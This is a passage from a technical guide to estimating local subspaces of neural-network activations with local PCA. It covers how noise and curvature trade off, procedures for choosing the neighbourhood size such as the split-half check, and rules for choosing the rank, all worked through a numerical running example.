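They explain the limit by picturing the noise. In many dimensions, the noise perpendicular to the surface has nearly constant length, so it lies close to a sphere of radius σ√(D − d), and the surface should bend less sharply than this sphere. This explanation relies on the surface bending in every normal direction. In the running example, the sphere has a radius of 1.28 and a curvature of 0.78. The bowl has a curvature of 2 but still meets the condition because it bends into only one of the 4,086 normal directions.

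### When curvature tilts the estimated plane

Curvature causes little error when the points lie symmetrically around the centre. On the parabola y = x², each point at x then has a counterpart at −x with the same height, so position and height are uncorrelated. The leading direction is therefore horizontal, which matches the true tangent, and height appears as a second direction with a smaller variance. In the running example, curvature likewise adds an eleventh direction. Keeping ten directions still recovers the tangent space as long as the tangent variance is larger than the curvature variance.

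So there is no trade-off at the bottom of the bowl. The tangent variance is larger at every radius up to 1, so widening the neighbourhood only reduces the noise error. The bound keeps falling as r increases to 1, where it is about 0.63.

If the points instead lie on one side, filling the parabola evenly from x = 0 to x = 0.4, the leading direction tilts 22 degrees from the tangent at x = 0. For points between 0 and 0.2, the tilt is 11 degrees, so halving the radius halves the error.

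Singer and Wu proved a general version of this for noise-free points on a smooth surface in *Vector Diffusion Maps and the Connection Laplacian* (2011). The product of a point's position and its height changes sign when the direction from the centre is reversed, so it cancels over a full ball, except for a remainder that tilts the plane by an angle of order r². This remaining tilt comes partly from the surface's finer shape and partly from uneven density, since a sparser side does not fully cancel a denser one. Near an edge of the surface, part of the ball is empty, so the cancellation fails and the tilt is of order r.

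An analyst may be able to detect a lopsided neighbourhood from its mean. Aamari, Aaron and Levrard (2021), in *Minimax Boundary Estimation and Estimation with Boundary*, describe an earlier method that looks for edges this way, because the mean of points near an edge shifts away from it. They note that a sudden change in density can cause the same shift far from any edge. This ambiguity matters less for local PCA, since uneven density can also tilt the fitted plane.

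In high dimensions, a much larger share of points lies near an edge than on everyday surfaces. In the running example, only about one point in a thousand has a tangent radius below 0.5. The rest lie within 0.5 of the rim, so a neighbourhood of radius 0.5 around any of them is cut off on one side. The bottom of the bowl is therefore an unusually favourable centre, and results for it should be read as a best case.

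### Simulations of the trade-off

To check the bound, Kaslovsky and Meyer drew 1.25 million points from a three-dimensional surface in 20 dimensions, over a ball of radius 1. They ran local PCA on neighbourhoods of increasing size, compared each result with the known tangent space, and averaged over ten trials.

On a flat surface with noise of 0.01 per coordinate, the error fell in proportion to 1/√k. On a curved surface without noise, the error rose with the radius and levelled off at its maximum once the estimated subspace included a direction perpendicular to the surface. With both curvature and noise, the error was high at small and large radii and low in between.

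The range of radii with low error depended on the shape of the surface. One surface was tube-like, with much stronger curvature in one tangent direction than in the other two. Another had the same curvature, 1.02, in all three tangent directions and all 17 normal directions. The two had the same total curvature by one of Kaslovsky and Meyer's measures, but the error stayed low up to larger radii on the evenly curved surface. That surface bends into all 17 normal directions together, so they act as a single direction with curvature 1.02 × √17, or about 4.2. By the formulas above, the variance in that direction exceeds the tangent variance beyond a radius of about 0.81.

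On the curved surfaces, the bound was higher than the true error but rose and fell with it. On the evenly curved surface with noise, the bound and the true error were lowest at different radii, but the true error was so flat in that range that it differed by less than half a degree between the two. An analyst who tries a few radii can therefore expect to get close to the best result.

Using the bound requires values for the dimension, the noise and the curvature, which an analyst would have to estimate. Kaslovsky and Meyer tested how much errors in these values matter on four-dimensional surfaces in ten dimensions:

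| Quantity varied | True values in the two tests | Best radius with true values | Effect of wrong values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dimension, from 1 to 7 | 4 in both | 0.45 and 0.30 | Chosen radius ranged from near the best to nearly the whole surface |
| Noise per coordinate, from 0 to 0.06 | 0.025 and 0.05 | 0.55 in both | Chosen radius stayed in the range where the error was low |
| The two smaller principal curvatures | 0.5 and 1 | 0.45 and 0.35 | Chosen radius stayed in the range where the error was low |

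Misjudging the largest curvatures changed the chosen radius. The choice is also sensitive to the dimension d, because d is the exponent in the relation between the number of neighbours k and the radius r. A wrong value of d changes the predicted number of points at every radius, as well as the expected tangent variance.

The mild effect of noise may not carry over to activations. With ten coordinates and the highest noise level tested, the noise allowance in the gap is only 0.016, compared with a tangent variance of 0.050 at a radius of 0.55. With 4,096 coordinates, the same noise level gives an allowance of 0.24, so the gap is negative at that radius.

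### Fewer points than coordinates

Neighbourhoods of activations commonly hold a few hundred points with several thousand coordinates each. With so few points, the noise variance in the sample is no longer roughly equal in every direction. In the running example, the noise has a total variance of 1.64 across 4,096 coordinates. After subtracting the mean, 105 points span only 104 directions, so the noise variance averages 0.016 in each of them, which is more than the variance of 0.013 in each true tangent direction.

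The spiked covariance model, which goes back to the statistician Johnstone, describes this situation. It assumes that a few directions, called spikes, have extra variance, and that the noise has equal variance in all directions. Two ratios determine the result:

- g = D/k, the number of coordinates per point
- s, the signal variance in a spike divided by the noise variance

When D and k are both large, PCA can detect a spike only if s > √g, where g = D/k. This threshold follows from a rough argument. The signal contributes about k × s × σ² to the sum of squares along its own direction, while chance alignments among the noise vectors of the k points contribute on the order of σ² × √(kD) along some other direction. The signal stands out when its contribution is larger, which requires s > √(D/k).

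Above the threshold, the squared cosine of the angle between the true and estimated directions approaches

(1 − g/s²) / (1 + g/s)

Below the threshold, the squared cosine tends to zero, so the estimated direction is essentially random. *High-Dimensional Data Analysis for Elliptically Symmetric Distributions* (2026) credits versions of these results to Paul, to Nadler, and to Johnstone and Lu.

In the running example, all ten tangent directions have the same variance. *On determining the number of spikes in a high-dimensional spiked population model* (2011) uses the same threshold for equal spikes. PCA cannot tell equal spikes apart, but only the subspace they span matters, so the squared cosine can be read as an average over the ten principal angles.

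For a radius of 0.5, g is 4,096/977, or 4.19, and s is 0.0208/0.0004, or 52.1. This makes g/s about 0.081 and g/s² about 0.0015, so the squared cosine is 0.9985/1.081, or 0.92. The other radii work the same way:

| Radius r | g = D/k | s | Threshold √g | Squared cosine | Angle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 39.1 | 33.3 | 6.25 | 0.44 | 48° |
| 0.5 | 4.19 | 52.1 | 2.05 | 0.92 | 16° |
| 0.6 | 0.68 | 75.0 | 0.82 | 0.99 | 5° |

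These figures assume the analyst chooses neighbours by true distance. With the noisy ranking described earlier, the same number of points would cover a wider region. The figure for a radius of 0.4 is less certain than the others, because the formula assumes far more points than spikes, and this neighbourhood has 105 points for ten spikes.

Detecting a direction takes a much weaker signal than estimating it accurately. At a radius of 0.4, the signal is more than five times the threshold, but the estimate is still off by 48 degrees. When s is far above the threshold, the squared cosine is close to 1/(1 + g/s), so it reaches 0.5 only when k × s is about D, and 0.9 only when k × s is about 9D.

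The improvement with radius is steep because k grows as r¹⁰ and s as r², which makes g/s fall as r¹². Increasing the radius from 0.4 to 0.5 reduces g/s by a factor of almost 15. Collecting more activations also reduces g/s, without widening the neighbourhood. With ten million points instead of one million, a neighbourhood of radius 0.4 would hold about 1,049 points and give a squared cosine of 0.89.

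A global PCA also helps by reducing D, though it carries the risk to local directions described earlier. If the analyst keeps only its eleven leading directions, even the 105-point neighbourhood gives a squared cosine above 0.99.

In this model, PCA can detect curvature at a radius of 0.5 but not at 0.4. At 0.4, the curvature variance is 1.3 times the noise variance, below the detection threshold of 6.25. At 0.5, the ratio rises to 3.1 and the threshold falls to 2.05. A small neighbourhood can therefore look flat because noise hides the curvature.

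Eigenvalues are unreliable in such neighbourhoods too. *Covariance Matrix Estimation for the Cryo-EM Heterogeneity Problem* (2013) gives the PCA eigenvalue for a spike as the sum of the signal and noise variances, multiplied by 1 + g/s. For the three radii in the table, this formula gives 0.030, 0.023 and 0.031, even though the true tangent variance rises steadily from 0.013 to 0.030. A procedure that looks for eigenvalues growing in proportion to r² would give the wrong result here.

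### Why the bound and the spiked model disagree

For the same data, the bound of Kaslovsky and Meyer gives no information below a radius of about 0.59, because the gap is negative. At a radius of 0.5, for instance, the noise allowance alone (0.027) exceeds the tangent variance (0.021). At 0.6 the gap is only 0.0006 and the bound is 144, although the error cannot exceed 4.47. The spiked model predicts an error of about 0.43 at that radius. The bound falls below 4.47 only near a radius of 0.73, where the neighbourhood holds about 40,000 points.

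Most of the difference comes from the noise allowance. Noise with variance σ² in every direction raises all the eigenvalues of the underlying covariance matrix by σ² without rotating the eigenvectors. But the bound combines the noise variance over all normal directions, which multiplies 0.0004 by about 64 and makes this harmless noise look larger than the signal. If the gap were the tangent variance alone, the bound at 0.6 would be 2.9 instead of 144.

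The bound also overestimates the leakage. At a radius of 0.6, more than half of the leakage estimate comes from the term A r³, which must cover any surface with the same total curvature. In this evenly curved bowl, the typical correlation between position and height is more than fifty times smaller than that term. If the leakage included only the term for position and noise, and the gap included only the tangent variance, the bound would be 0.85, twice the spiked model's figure.

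Other bounds of this kind have the same weakness. Hu, Han and Yang (2026), in *Geometric Fluctuations of the sin Θ Distance in High-Dimensional Principal Subspace Estimation*, simulated 1,000 points with 500 coordinates and 20 spikes. They strengthened 19 of the spikes from about 1.1 to 4 times the variance of the weakest one. The actual error fell, as expected with stronger signals, but two standard bounds rose and exceeded the largest possible error.

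The bound is still useful because it covers curvature and is meant to hold with a stated probability, while the spiked formula describes the typical result for flat data with one noise level. But the bound gives no guarantee in the running example, because the full theorem's corrections for limited samples, with the constants that Kaslovsky and Meyer suggest, make the gap negative at every radius up to 1. For activations, the spiked model is therefore the better guide to the size of the noise error, and the bound is mainly useful for seeing where curvature begins to matter.

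The spiked formula's weak point is its assumption that noise has equal variance in every direction. In activations, what an analyst treats as noise may include many weak features of the network, whose variances differ. Hu and colleagues' approximation allows for different variances, and in their simulation it matched the average error almost exactly. But it requires estimating the variance in all the remaining directions, which is difficult with a few hundred points.

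Some of the noise error is specific to local PCA. *Robust Tangent Space Estimation via Laplacian Eigenvector Gradient Orthogonalization* (2025) presents a method that links nearby points into a graph and finds functions that vary slowly across it. The directions in which these functions change near a point give its tangent space, and in the reported experiments the estimates were much more robust to noise than those of local PCA. *Estimation of Riemannian Quantities from Noisy Data via Density Derivatives* (2026) derives the tangent space from how the density of points curves. On a torus in three dimensions, this gave smaller errors than local PCA, especially with few points or strong noise. However, three coordinates are far fewer than 4,096, and estimating a density becomes much harder as coordinates are added.

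## Procedures for picking the neighbourhood size

The best neighbourhood size depends on the local dimension, the noise and the curvature, which an analyst rarely knows. Some procedures fix the size beforehand, while others run local PCA at many sizes and look for signs that noise or curvature dominates. Noise in thousands of coordinates interferes with several of these procedures, so some calculations below use the reduced example, which is the running example reduced by global PCA to its eleven leading directions.

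### A fixed size for every neighbourhood

The simplest procedure has three steps:

1. Choose one k or one radius r.
2. For each centre, take the k nearest activations, or all activations within r.
3. Run local PCA on them.

*Less is More* (2025), which estimates the local dimension of token representations in language models, uses 128 neighbours from a sample of 60,000 tokens and separately checks how the estimates change with the number of neighbours. Shafran and colleagues instead used clustering, starting their regions from K-means on 4 million activations. At K = 32,000, the initial clusters held 125 activations on average.

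A single size works badly when density varies. Suppose one part of the running example had a tenth of the usual density. A radius of 0.5 would hold 98 points there instead of 977, and the error predicted by the spiked model would rise from 16 to 42 degrees. A fixed k works better, because with d = 10 the radius has to grow by only 26% to hold the same number of points. On a curve, where d = 1, the radius would have to grow tenfold, which could extend the neighbourhood past several bends.

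Neither a fixed k nor a fixed radius adjusts to curvature. If the surface in the running example bent four times as sharply, the tangent variance would exceed the curvature variance only at radii below about 0.51. At a radius of 0.6, local PCA would rank the normal direction first and drop one of the ten tangent directions.

Kaslovsky and Meyer illustrate both kinds of error on a noisy two-dimensional surface in three dimensions. The estimated planes pointed in random directions when they used a small fixed radius, and were misaligned where the surface bends when they used a large one. When the radius varied from point to point, the planes were accurate almost everywhere except in one small, very curved region.

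### Theoretical rates for the radius

In theory, the radius should shrink as the number of points n grows. Singer and Wu recommend a radius proportional to n^(−1/(d+1)) for a surface with an edge and n^(−1/(d+2)) for one without, where d is the surface's dimension. To use either formula, an analyst estimates d, decides whether the surface has an edge, and multiplies the result by a constant.

The theory does not specify that constant, and the number of points in a neighbourhood depends heavily on it. The bowl in the running example has an edge, so the rate gives 1,000,000^(−1/11), or 0.28. A neighbourhood at the bottom of the bowl would hold about 3,600 points with a constant of 2, but only three or four with a constant of 1, which is too few to span ten directions.

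Aamari and colleagues prove a more explicit result for noise-free points. Their radius is

h = (C × log n / (n − 1))^(1/d)

where C combines an unspecified constant with the highest and lowest densities on the surface. The largest tilt of any estimated plane is then at most proportional to h/τ. Here τ is a lower limit on the reach, the distance one can move away from the surface before some point has two nearest points on it. The result holds only when n is large enough that h is at most τ/32, among other conditions. The bowl has a reach of 0.5, so h would have to be below 0.016. Even with C set to 1, that would take about 5 × 10¹⁹ points.

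These rates are more useful for adjusting a radius that already works. If an analyst with a good radius collects ten times as many activations, Singer and Wu's rate for d = 10 would multiply the radius by 0.81 and increase k by 23%. However, the noise in each activation stays the same as n grows, so a radius that keeps shrinking eventually captures mostly noise.

### Multiscale singular values

An analyst can also look at how the variance in each direction changes with the radius. Little, Jung and Maggioni, in *Multiscale Estimation of Intrinsic Dimensionality of Data Sets*, introduced a method based on this idea, and Little, Maggioni and Rosasco (2012), in *Multiscale Geometric Methods for Data Sets I*, studied it further. The method uses singular values, which are the square roots of the eigenvalues when suitably scaled, so each one is the standard deviation of the points along a direction.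 Medina, Ness and colleagues (2018), in *Heuristic Framework for Multi-Scale Testing of the Multi-Manifold Hypothesis*, summarise the procedure, which amounts to the following:

1. Choose a centre and a series of radii.
2. Run local PCA at each radius and record the singular values.
3. Leave out the radii at which noise makes the values erratic.
4. Fit a curve to each remaining singular value as a function of the radius. Tangent values grow in proportion to r and curvature values in proportion to r², while noise values stay roughly constant.
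5. Choose a radius at which the tangent values are well above the noise and the curvature values are still small.

(Medina and colleagues give these growth rates for the squared singular values, but in the surface model used here they hold for the singular values themselves.)

In the reduced example, as the radius r increases from 0.5 to 0.6, the tangent values grow as r^0.99 and the curvature value grows as r^1.6. Between 0.6 and 1, the curvature exponent rises to 1.9 as the noise becomes less important.

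The pattern is hard to recognise with all 4,096 coordinates because noise inflates the eigenvalues of small neighbourhoods and makes their true radius hard to measure. Even if the eigenvalues were exact, the tangent eigenvalues would appear to grow as about the fifth power of the observed radius.

A high local dimension also narrows the range of radii. In the running example, going from 105 points to the whole surface multiplies the radius by only 2.5, which makes it hard to distinguish scaling with r from scaling with r². On a curve, the same range of k would multiply the radius by almost 10,000.

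The 2017 version of *Multiscale Geometric Methods for Data Sets I* has a more encouraging theoretical result. At the most informative radii, the measured covariance matrices are close to their noise-free values once the number of points in the ball is proportional to d. Ten points per dimension can still be too few. The neighbourhood of radius 0.4 has about that many, yet the spiked model gives an error of 48 degrees.

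*Scaffoldings and Spines* (2016) points out that a steady pattern can also be misleading, because local PCA may find the same number of dominant directions at several radii where two flat pieces cross. For example, a line passing through a plane gives three dominant directions near the crossing, although neither piece is three-dimensional. Deciding which values belong to noise, curvature or the tangent space also requires judgement. *multiscaleSVD*, an R implementation, relies on heuristics for this step, which its documentation calls the main challenge.

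### The largest radius with enough explained variance

Zhang, Mezrag and colleagues (2025), in *Principal Curvatures Estimation with Applications to Single Cell Data*, replace the study of growth rates with a single threshold. Their method, adaptive local PCA, is for surfaces in three dimensions and works as follows:

1. Increase the radius from zero to a fifth of the largest distance between any two points.
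2. At each radius, run local PCA, giving more weight to points near the centre.
3. Compute the share of the variance that the two leading directions explain.
4. Choose the largest radius at which this share is above a threshold.

A curved surface deviates more from any plane as the radius grows, so the share eventually falls. The method adapts to each centre, but the analyst still has to choose the threshold.

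Zhang and colleagues tested the method on 5,000 points from each of three surfaces, using the fitted planes to estimate Gaussian curvature, the product of the two principal curvatures. Without noise, the estimates correlated with the true values at 0.996 on a torus, 0.988 on an ellipsoid and 0.747 on a saddle. With noise of 0.1 per coordinate, the correlations fell to 0.865, 0.325 and 0.603. The method mostly did better than the two alternatives tested, but the drop on the ellipsoid shows how sensitive it can be to noise. The experiments measured the error in the curvature, which depends on more than the angle of the plane.

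When extended to activations, the rule can select too few points. With eleven points, ten directions always explain 100% of the variance. In the running example with all 4,096 coordinates, this share falls quickly as the neighbourhood grows. At a radius of 1 it is 34%, because most of the variance is noise outside the tangent space. A threshold of 90% would therefore select a neighbourhood of about a dozen points, whose estimated subspace would be almost entirely noise.

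The reduced example avoids this problem, but the result depends strongly on the threshold. A threshold of 99% gives a radius of 0.61 with about 7,500 points, while 98% gives a radius of 0.92 with about 410,000. Both radii exceed the search limit of a fifth of the largest distance, which is only about 0.4.

### Minimising an error bound

Kaslovsky and Meyer's bound on the subspace error leads to a more formal procedure:

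1. Estimate the local dimension, the noise, the curvature and a cleaner position for the centre.
2. Put these values into the bound and compute it for a series of radii.
3. Choose the radius with the lowest bound, and repeat for every centre.

The bound has the advantage of addressing the error in the subspace directly, but for activations it is often uninformative in small neighbourhoods, as the running example showed. The noise estimate can also be wrong. In the 105-point neighbourhood, for instance, the noise variance per available direction is 40 times its true value per coordinate.

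Curvature is harder still to estimate. A common approach is to fit tangent spaces at two nearby centres and measure how much they differ. In *Curvature of High-Dimensional Data*, Chen, Latifi Jebelli and Rockmore (2025) estimate curvature as 2 sin(θ/2) divided by the distance between the centres, where θ is the angle between the two spaces. They argue that noise increasingly biases such estimates as the dimension rises, until there may be almost no chance of getting close to the true value.

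Suppose, for instance, that the surface in the running example were flat and the two centres were 0.5 apart, with each estimated subspace off by 16 degrees. The two errors would point in different directions, so the subspaces would differ by about 23 degrees, and the formula would give a curvature of 0.8 instead of zero. Chen and colleagues correct for this bias by modelling the noise in the estimated planes, and they tested the correction on spheres of up to twelve dimensions. But their formulas are for surfaces with one normal direction, and the surface in the running example has 4,086.

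### Soft neighbourhoods

Every procedure so far draws a boundary around the neighbourhood, so a small amount of noise can move a point in or out. Jones (2024), in *Manifold Diffusion Geometry*, instead lets every point contribute, with a weight that falls smoothly with distance. The method has four steps:

1. Give each pair of points x and y the weight exp(−|x − y|² / (ε ρ(x) ρ(y))). The functions ρ adjust the width of the neighbourhood to the local density, and an automatic rule sets ε.
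2. Use the weights to estimate how heat would spread through the data.
3. At each point, form a matrix with D rows and D columns that describes how the coordinates change together along the directions in which heat can flow.
4. Keep the d eigenvectors with the largest eigenvalues.

The method is closely related to local PCA. If the weights at each point add up to 1, the matrix is, up to a scale factor, a weighted covariance of the differences between that point and all the others. Singer and Wu's version of local PCA also gives nearby points more weight, but it keeps a fixed boundary.

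Jones compared diffusion geometry with local PCA on points from a torus in three dimensions, varying the number of points and the noise. The error was the angle between the estimated and true normal directions, averaged over the torus and ten runs. Local PCA with k = 5 was accurate on clean data but very sensitive to noise. With k = 100, it tolerated noise better but needed dense data. Diffusion geometry was comparable to or better than both, and its advantage was clearest with fewer than 1,000 points and noise above 0.02.

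This shows that one fixed k is a poor choice across very different data sets. It is weaker evidence that soft neighbourhoods are better than a well-chosen k, since Jones tried only two values of k and no adaptive version of local PCA.

Jones limited the tests to surfaces of at most three dimensions and argues that noisy data cannot support much more. If 50 points are enough to recognise a circle, similar certainty might take about 50^d points in d dimensions, or roughly 10¹⁷ for the running example. Computation is another obstacle, because finding all the eigenvectors takes on the order of D³ operations per point with D coordinates, or about 70 billion when D is 4,096. Jones notes that computing only the leading eigenvectors would take fewer operations.

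### The split-half check

An analyst can measure the noise error of any of these neighbourhoods without knowing the true subspace:

1. Take the k nearest activations to a centre and divide them at random into two halves.
2. Run local PCA on each half, keeping the same rank R.
3. Compute the principal angles between the two subspaces.
4. Repeat with other random splits, other centres and other values of k, and plot the angles against k.

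If noise dominates, the two halves give very different subspaces. As k grows, the noise averages out and the principal angles between the two subspaces fall. Plotting each angle separately helps reveal a rank that is too high, which leaves one or two angles near 90 degrees even when the other directions are stable.

The spiked model relates these angles to the error. In thousands of dimensions, the noise tilts the two estimates in nearly unrelated directions. If each estimate makes an angle α with the true subspace, the cosine of the angle between the two is therefore about cos² α. The table applies this to the running example, with all 4,096 coordinates and neighbours chosen by true distance:

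| Radius r | Points in each half | Angle between the halves | Error with all k points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 52 | 74° | 48° |
| 0.5 | 488 | 31° | 16° |
| 0.6 | 3,023 | 11° | 5° |

An analyst can observe only the angle between the halves, but when the angles are small, the noise error with all k points is about half that angle.

The check doesn't detect curvature error, since both halves cover the same bent region. On the one-sided parabola described earlier, the estimate from each half would have nearly the same 22-degree tilt if the half held enough points, so the angle between the estimates would be close to zero. More data brings the two estimates closer together but doesn't make them more accurate.

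Comparing the two halves also fails to reveal other errors they share. Both use the same centre and neighbour list, so a noisy centre or a group of unrelated hubs affects both. Activations from one document can resemble each other for reasons unrelated to the region, so it is better to keep all activations from a document in the same half.

The analyst can check for curvature error by comparing the subspace at one k with the subspace at a much larger k. Noise alone should rotate the subspace by no more than about half the split-half angle at the smaller k. A larger rotation suggests curvature, uneven density or a neighbourhood that includes another region. On the parabola, widening the neighbourhood from 0.2 to 0.4 rotates the line by another 11 degrees. The radius grows slowly with k when d is high, so the two values of k should be as far apart as the data allow.

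### Use on neural-network representations

The procedures differ in what they require and in the data on which researchers have tried them:

| Procedure | Values to supply | Work for each centre | Tested on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed size | k or r | One local PCA | Language models |
| Theoretical rate | d and an unknown constant | One local PCA | Artificial surfaces |
| Multiscale singular values | Radii and growth thresholds | One local PCA per radius | Artificial and real data, including an image generator |
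| Explained variance | d and a threshold | One local PCA per radius | Artificial surfaces and single-cell data |
| Error bound | d, noise and curvature | One bound per radius, then one local PCA | Artificial surfaces |
| Soft neighbourhoods | d, or an estimate of it | Weights for all n points and one large matrix | Artificial surfaces |

For one centre in the running example, computing the distances to all the other points takes about 4 billion multiplications. A local PCA on 977 points takes about another 4 billion. The analyst can sort the distances once and reuse them for every radius, so even the multiscale procedure is practical for a thousand centres.

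Li, Li and colleagues (2026) give the closest application of multiscale singular values in *LatentGandr*, a tool for exploring the image generator StyleGAN2. The generator builds each picture from a list of 512 numbers. For pictures of wild animals, they found five directions whose singular values grew with the radius, and they detected no significant curvature. They then covered the data with balls of the largest suitable radius and ran PCA within each ball. Six local directions reconstructed the data better than eight global ones.

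That result supports local fitting, but it doesn't show that the radius was right, because smaller neighbourhoods usually reduce reconstruction error. Li and colleagues also averaged the singular values over all centres before choosing the radius, so they used one radius for every region. This has the same weakness as any other fixed size.

Doimo (2025), in *An unsupervised tour through the hidden pathways of deep neural networks*, estimates the dimension of activations in two image networks, ResNet152 and iGPT, at a range of neighbourhood sizes. His method uses the distances to nearer and farther neighbours, without fitting a subspace. Noise raises the estimate when the neighbourhood is about as small as the noise. A range of sizes over which the estimate stays constant is therefore a reasonable starting point for local PCA, though it does not show whether the directions are accurate.

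### A recommended sequence

For activations, it makes sense to measure noise error first, since this requires the fewest assumptions:

1. Choose about a thousand centres and sort their neighbours by distance. If a global PCA has reduced the noise, keep the original activations as well, so that a later fit can recover directions the global PCA removed.
2. Choose a provisional rank and run the split-half check at values of k that double each time, such as 125, 250 and 500.
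3. For each centre, find the smallest k at which the split-half angles are acceptable. This is the lower limit.
4. Increase k further. Look for a turn in the subspace that noise cannot explain, or for singular values that grow about twice as fast as the leading ones on a logarithmic plot. The last k before either appears is the upper limit.
5. If most centres have overlapping ranges, use one k from the overlap. Otherwise, choose k separately for each centre or region.
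6. Repeat the main analysis at half and double the chosen k.

At the bottom of the bowl in the running example, a noise error of 10 degrees corresponds to a split-half angle of about 20 degrees. With all 4,096 coordinates, reaching that angle takes about 2,200 points, or a radius of 0.54. Curvature sets no upper limit on k at this centre, so an even larger k would be better. The upper limit matters more near the rim, where most of the points lie.

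### When no radius works

Sometimes, as the neighbourhood grows, curvature appears before the split-half angles become small. Then no neighbourhood size gives a reliable tangent space from the available data, and averaging over several unsuitable sizes won't solve the problem.

The most direct remedy is to collect more activations. An analyst who cares about only a few regions can run the model on text that produces activations there, which takes less work than enlarging the whole data set. But this changes the density, so the new texts should cover the region as evenly as possible. Removing noisy coordinates also helps, as long as the discarded directions don't contain local information.

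If curvature is the main obstacle, the analyst can keep more directions than the surface has dimensions. The larger subspace may describe a bent region well, but its individual directions no longer estimate the tangent space, so a change along one of them may move a point both along the surface and away from it.

If these remedies fail at only some centres, the analyst can leave those centres out and report how many were omitted. If they fail almost everywhere, the centres of the regions may still be useful on their own, as they were in Shafran and colleagues' test on facts about places.

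## Deciding how many dimensions a local subspace has

After fixing the neighbourhood size, the analyst has to choose the rank R from the eigenvalues that local PCA returns. R is often also used as an estimate of the local dimension d, although a curved region may span more directions than its surface has dimensions. The common rules for choosing R can give values that differ by a factor of seventy on the same neighbourhood.

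### One list of eigenvalues

In the running example with all 4,096 coordinates, a neighbourhood of radius 0.5 holds 977 points. Marchenko and Pastur worked out in 1967 which eigenvalues pure noise produces. When D and k are both large, the non-zero ones lie between σ²(1 − √g)² and σ²(1 + √g)², where σ² is the noise variance per coordinate and g = D/k. The upper limit is the noise edge. Here the noise eigenvalues run from 0.0004 to 0.0037, even though the true noise variance is 0.0004 in every direction. The spiked covariance model supplies the eigenvalues of the directions that contain signal:

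| Position in the list | Eigenvalue | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 10 | 0.0229 each | Tangent directions |
| 11 | 0.0039 | Curvature |
| 12 to 976 | From 0.0037 down to 0.0004 | Noise |
| 977 to 4,096 | 0 | Directions the points do not span |

In a real sample, the first ten would scatter by up to about 20% around their common value.

Only 976 eigenvalues are non-zero because k points can vary around their mean in at most k − 1 directions. The differences between the points and their mean add up to zero, so any k − 1 of them determine the last one. If every coordinate is noisy, the points vary in exactly k − 1 directions, so a rule that cannot separate noise from signal may return a number close to k − 1.

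### Rules based on shares of variance

Singer and Wu describe the most familiar rule, which keeps the smallest number of directions that together explain more than a fixed share of the variance, such as 90%. The rule assumes that the total variance outside the subspace is small. In the running example, each noise direction has a variance of only 0.0004, but 4,096 of them add up to 1.64. The ten tangent eigenvalues add up to 0.23, or 12% of the total, and the rule keeps about 730 directions to reach 90%.

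The estimated number of dimensions also depends heavily on the number of points. The same threshold gives about 90 dimensions at a radius of 0.4 and about 2,340 at 0.6. Lowering the threshold to 12% does not help much. It happens to give ten dimensions at 0.5, but it gives eight at both 0.4 and 0.6.

Fukunaga and Olsen (1971) proposed keeping every eigenvalue above 5% of the largest. This rule tests each direction separately, so thousands of weak directions cannot add up to outweigh a few strong ones. With unlimited points, it would discard the noise in the running example, where each noise direction has about 2% of the variance of a tangent direction. With 977 points, however, the largest noise eigenvalue is 16% of the largest overall, and about 660 eigenvalues exceed the cutoff. At a radius of 0.6, the cutoff is above the noise edge, and the rule gives 11 dimensions.

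The participation ratio avoids thresholds altogether. It is the square of the sum of the eigenvalues divided by the sum of their squares:

participation ratio = (Σλ)² / Σλ²

If m eigenvalues are equal and the rest are zero, the ratio is exactly m. For unequal eigenvalues, it gives an effective number of dimensions, which need not be whole. At a radius of 0.5, noise raises the ratio from 10.1 to about 395, because the many small eigenvalues add far more to the sum of eigenvalues than to the sum of their squares.

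These three rules are much more accurate when most of the noise is removed first. In the reduced example, which keeps only the eleven leading global directions, each of the ten tangent eigenvalues is about 0.0212 and the eleventh eigenvalue is 0.0016. The 90% threshold gives 10 dimensions and the participation ratio gives 10.1. The 5% rule still gives 11 because, even in noise-free data, the variance from curvature exceeds 5% of the tangent variance beyond a radius of about 0.46.

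### The largest gap

An analyst can also sort the eigenvalues in descending order and count those before the largest drop. In the list above, the largest drop follows the tenth eigenvalue, so this rule gives the true local dimension. The rule assumes that the signal directions have similar variances, well above those of the other directions. If one signal direction had ten times the variance of each of the other nine, the largest drop would come after the first eigenvalue and the rule would give 1.

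The rule must also exclude the zeros at the end of the list of eigenvalues. At a radius of 0.4, the drop after the tenth eigenvalue is 0.009, while the drop from the last non-zero eigenvalue to zero is 0.011. Including the zeros would give 104 dimensions.

### Comparing eigenvalues with noise

A more principled rule is to keep every eigenvalue above the noise edge, σ²(1 + √g)². At a radius of 0.5, the edge is 0.00372 and the eleventh eigenvalue is 0.00386, so the rule gives 11 dimensions.

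That is a margin of only 4%, so overestimating σ by 2% would change the answer to 10. Averaging the noise eigenvalues also overestimates the noise variance when there are fewer points than coordinates. Here the 965 noise eigenvalues average 0.0017, four times the true variance. Dividing their sum by the 4,085 coordinates that remain after removing eleven directions corrects this and gives 0.0004.

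Like the spiked model, the rule assumes equal noise in every direction. At a radius of 0.5, any single direction with more than 3.05 times the typical noise variance would rise above the edge. At 0.6 the factor is 1.82, and it approaches 1 as the number of points grows. If a network's weak features make the noise variance unequal across directions, a larger neighbourhood will tend to show more dimensions even on a flat surface.

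Gavish and Donoho derived a stricter cut in 2014. A direction can be detectable and still be so badly estimated that keeping it does more harm than good. Their threshold marks the point at which keeping a direction reduces the error in reconstructing the noise-free data. Written for eigenvalues, it is

σ² × [2(1 + g) + 8g / (1 + g + √(g² + 14g + 1))]

At a radius of 0.5 this cutoff is 0.0051, which excludes the eleventh direction and gives a rank of 10. At 0.4 the cutoff is 0.033, so the rule keeps none of the ten tangent directions, whose eigenvalues are about 0.030. The tangent directions are still detectable at that radius, but the estimates are 48 degrees off, and projecting the points onto them would add more noise than the signal it preserves. A rank of zero here is a reason to use a larger neighbourhood, not evidence that the region has no dimensions.

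Parallel analysis finds the noise level from the data themselves:

1. Shuffle the values of each coordinate separately among the points in the neighbourhood.
2. Run local PCA on the shuffled data and record the eigenvalues.
3. Repeat this, say, a hundred times.
4. Keep the leading eigenvalues of the real data that exceed 95% of the shuffled eigenvalues in the same position.

Shuffling breaks the correlations between coordinates but leaves the variance of each coordinate unchanged. The method therefore allows some coordinates to be noisier than others, which the simple noise edge does not, but it cannot detect structure that lies along single coordinates. The running example is an extreme case. Its tangent directions are the first ten coordinates, so the real and shuffled data have almost the same eigenvalues and the method finds roughly zero dimensions.

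Randomly rotating the data first fixes that problem, but strong directions can still make weaker ones harder to detect. The shuffled data still contain the variance of the ten tangent directions, now spread over all coordinates, which raises the noise edge from 0.0037 to 0.0042. This hides the eleventh direction, so parallel analysis gives 10.

### Testing on new points

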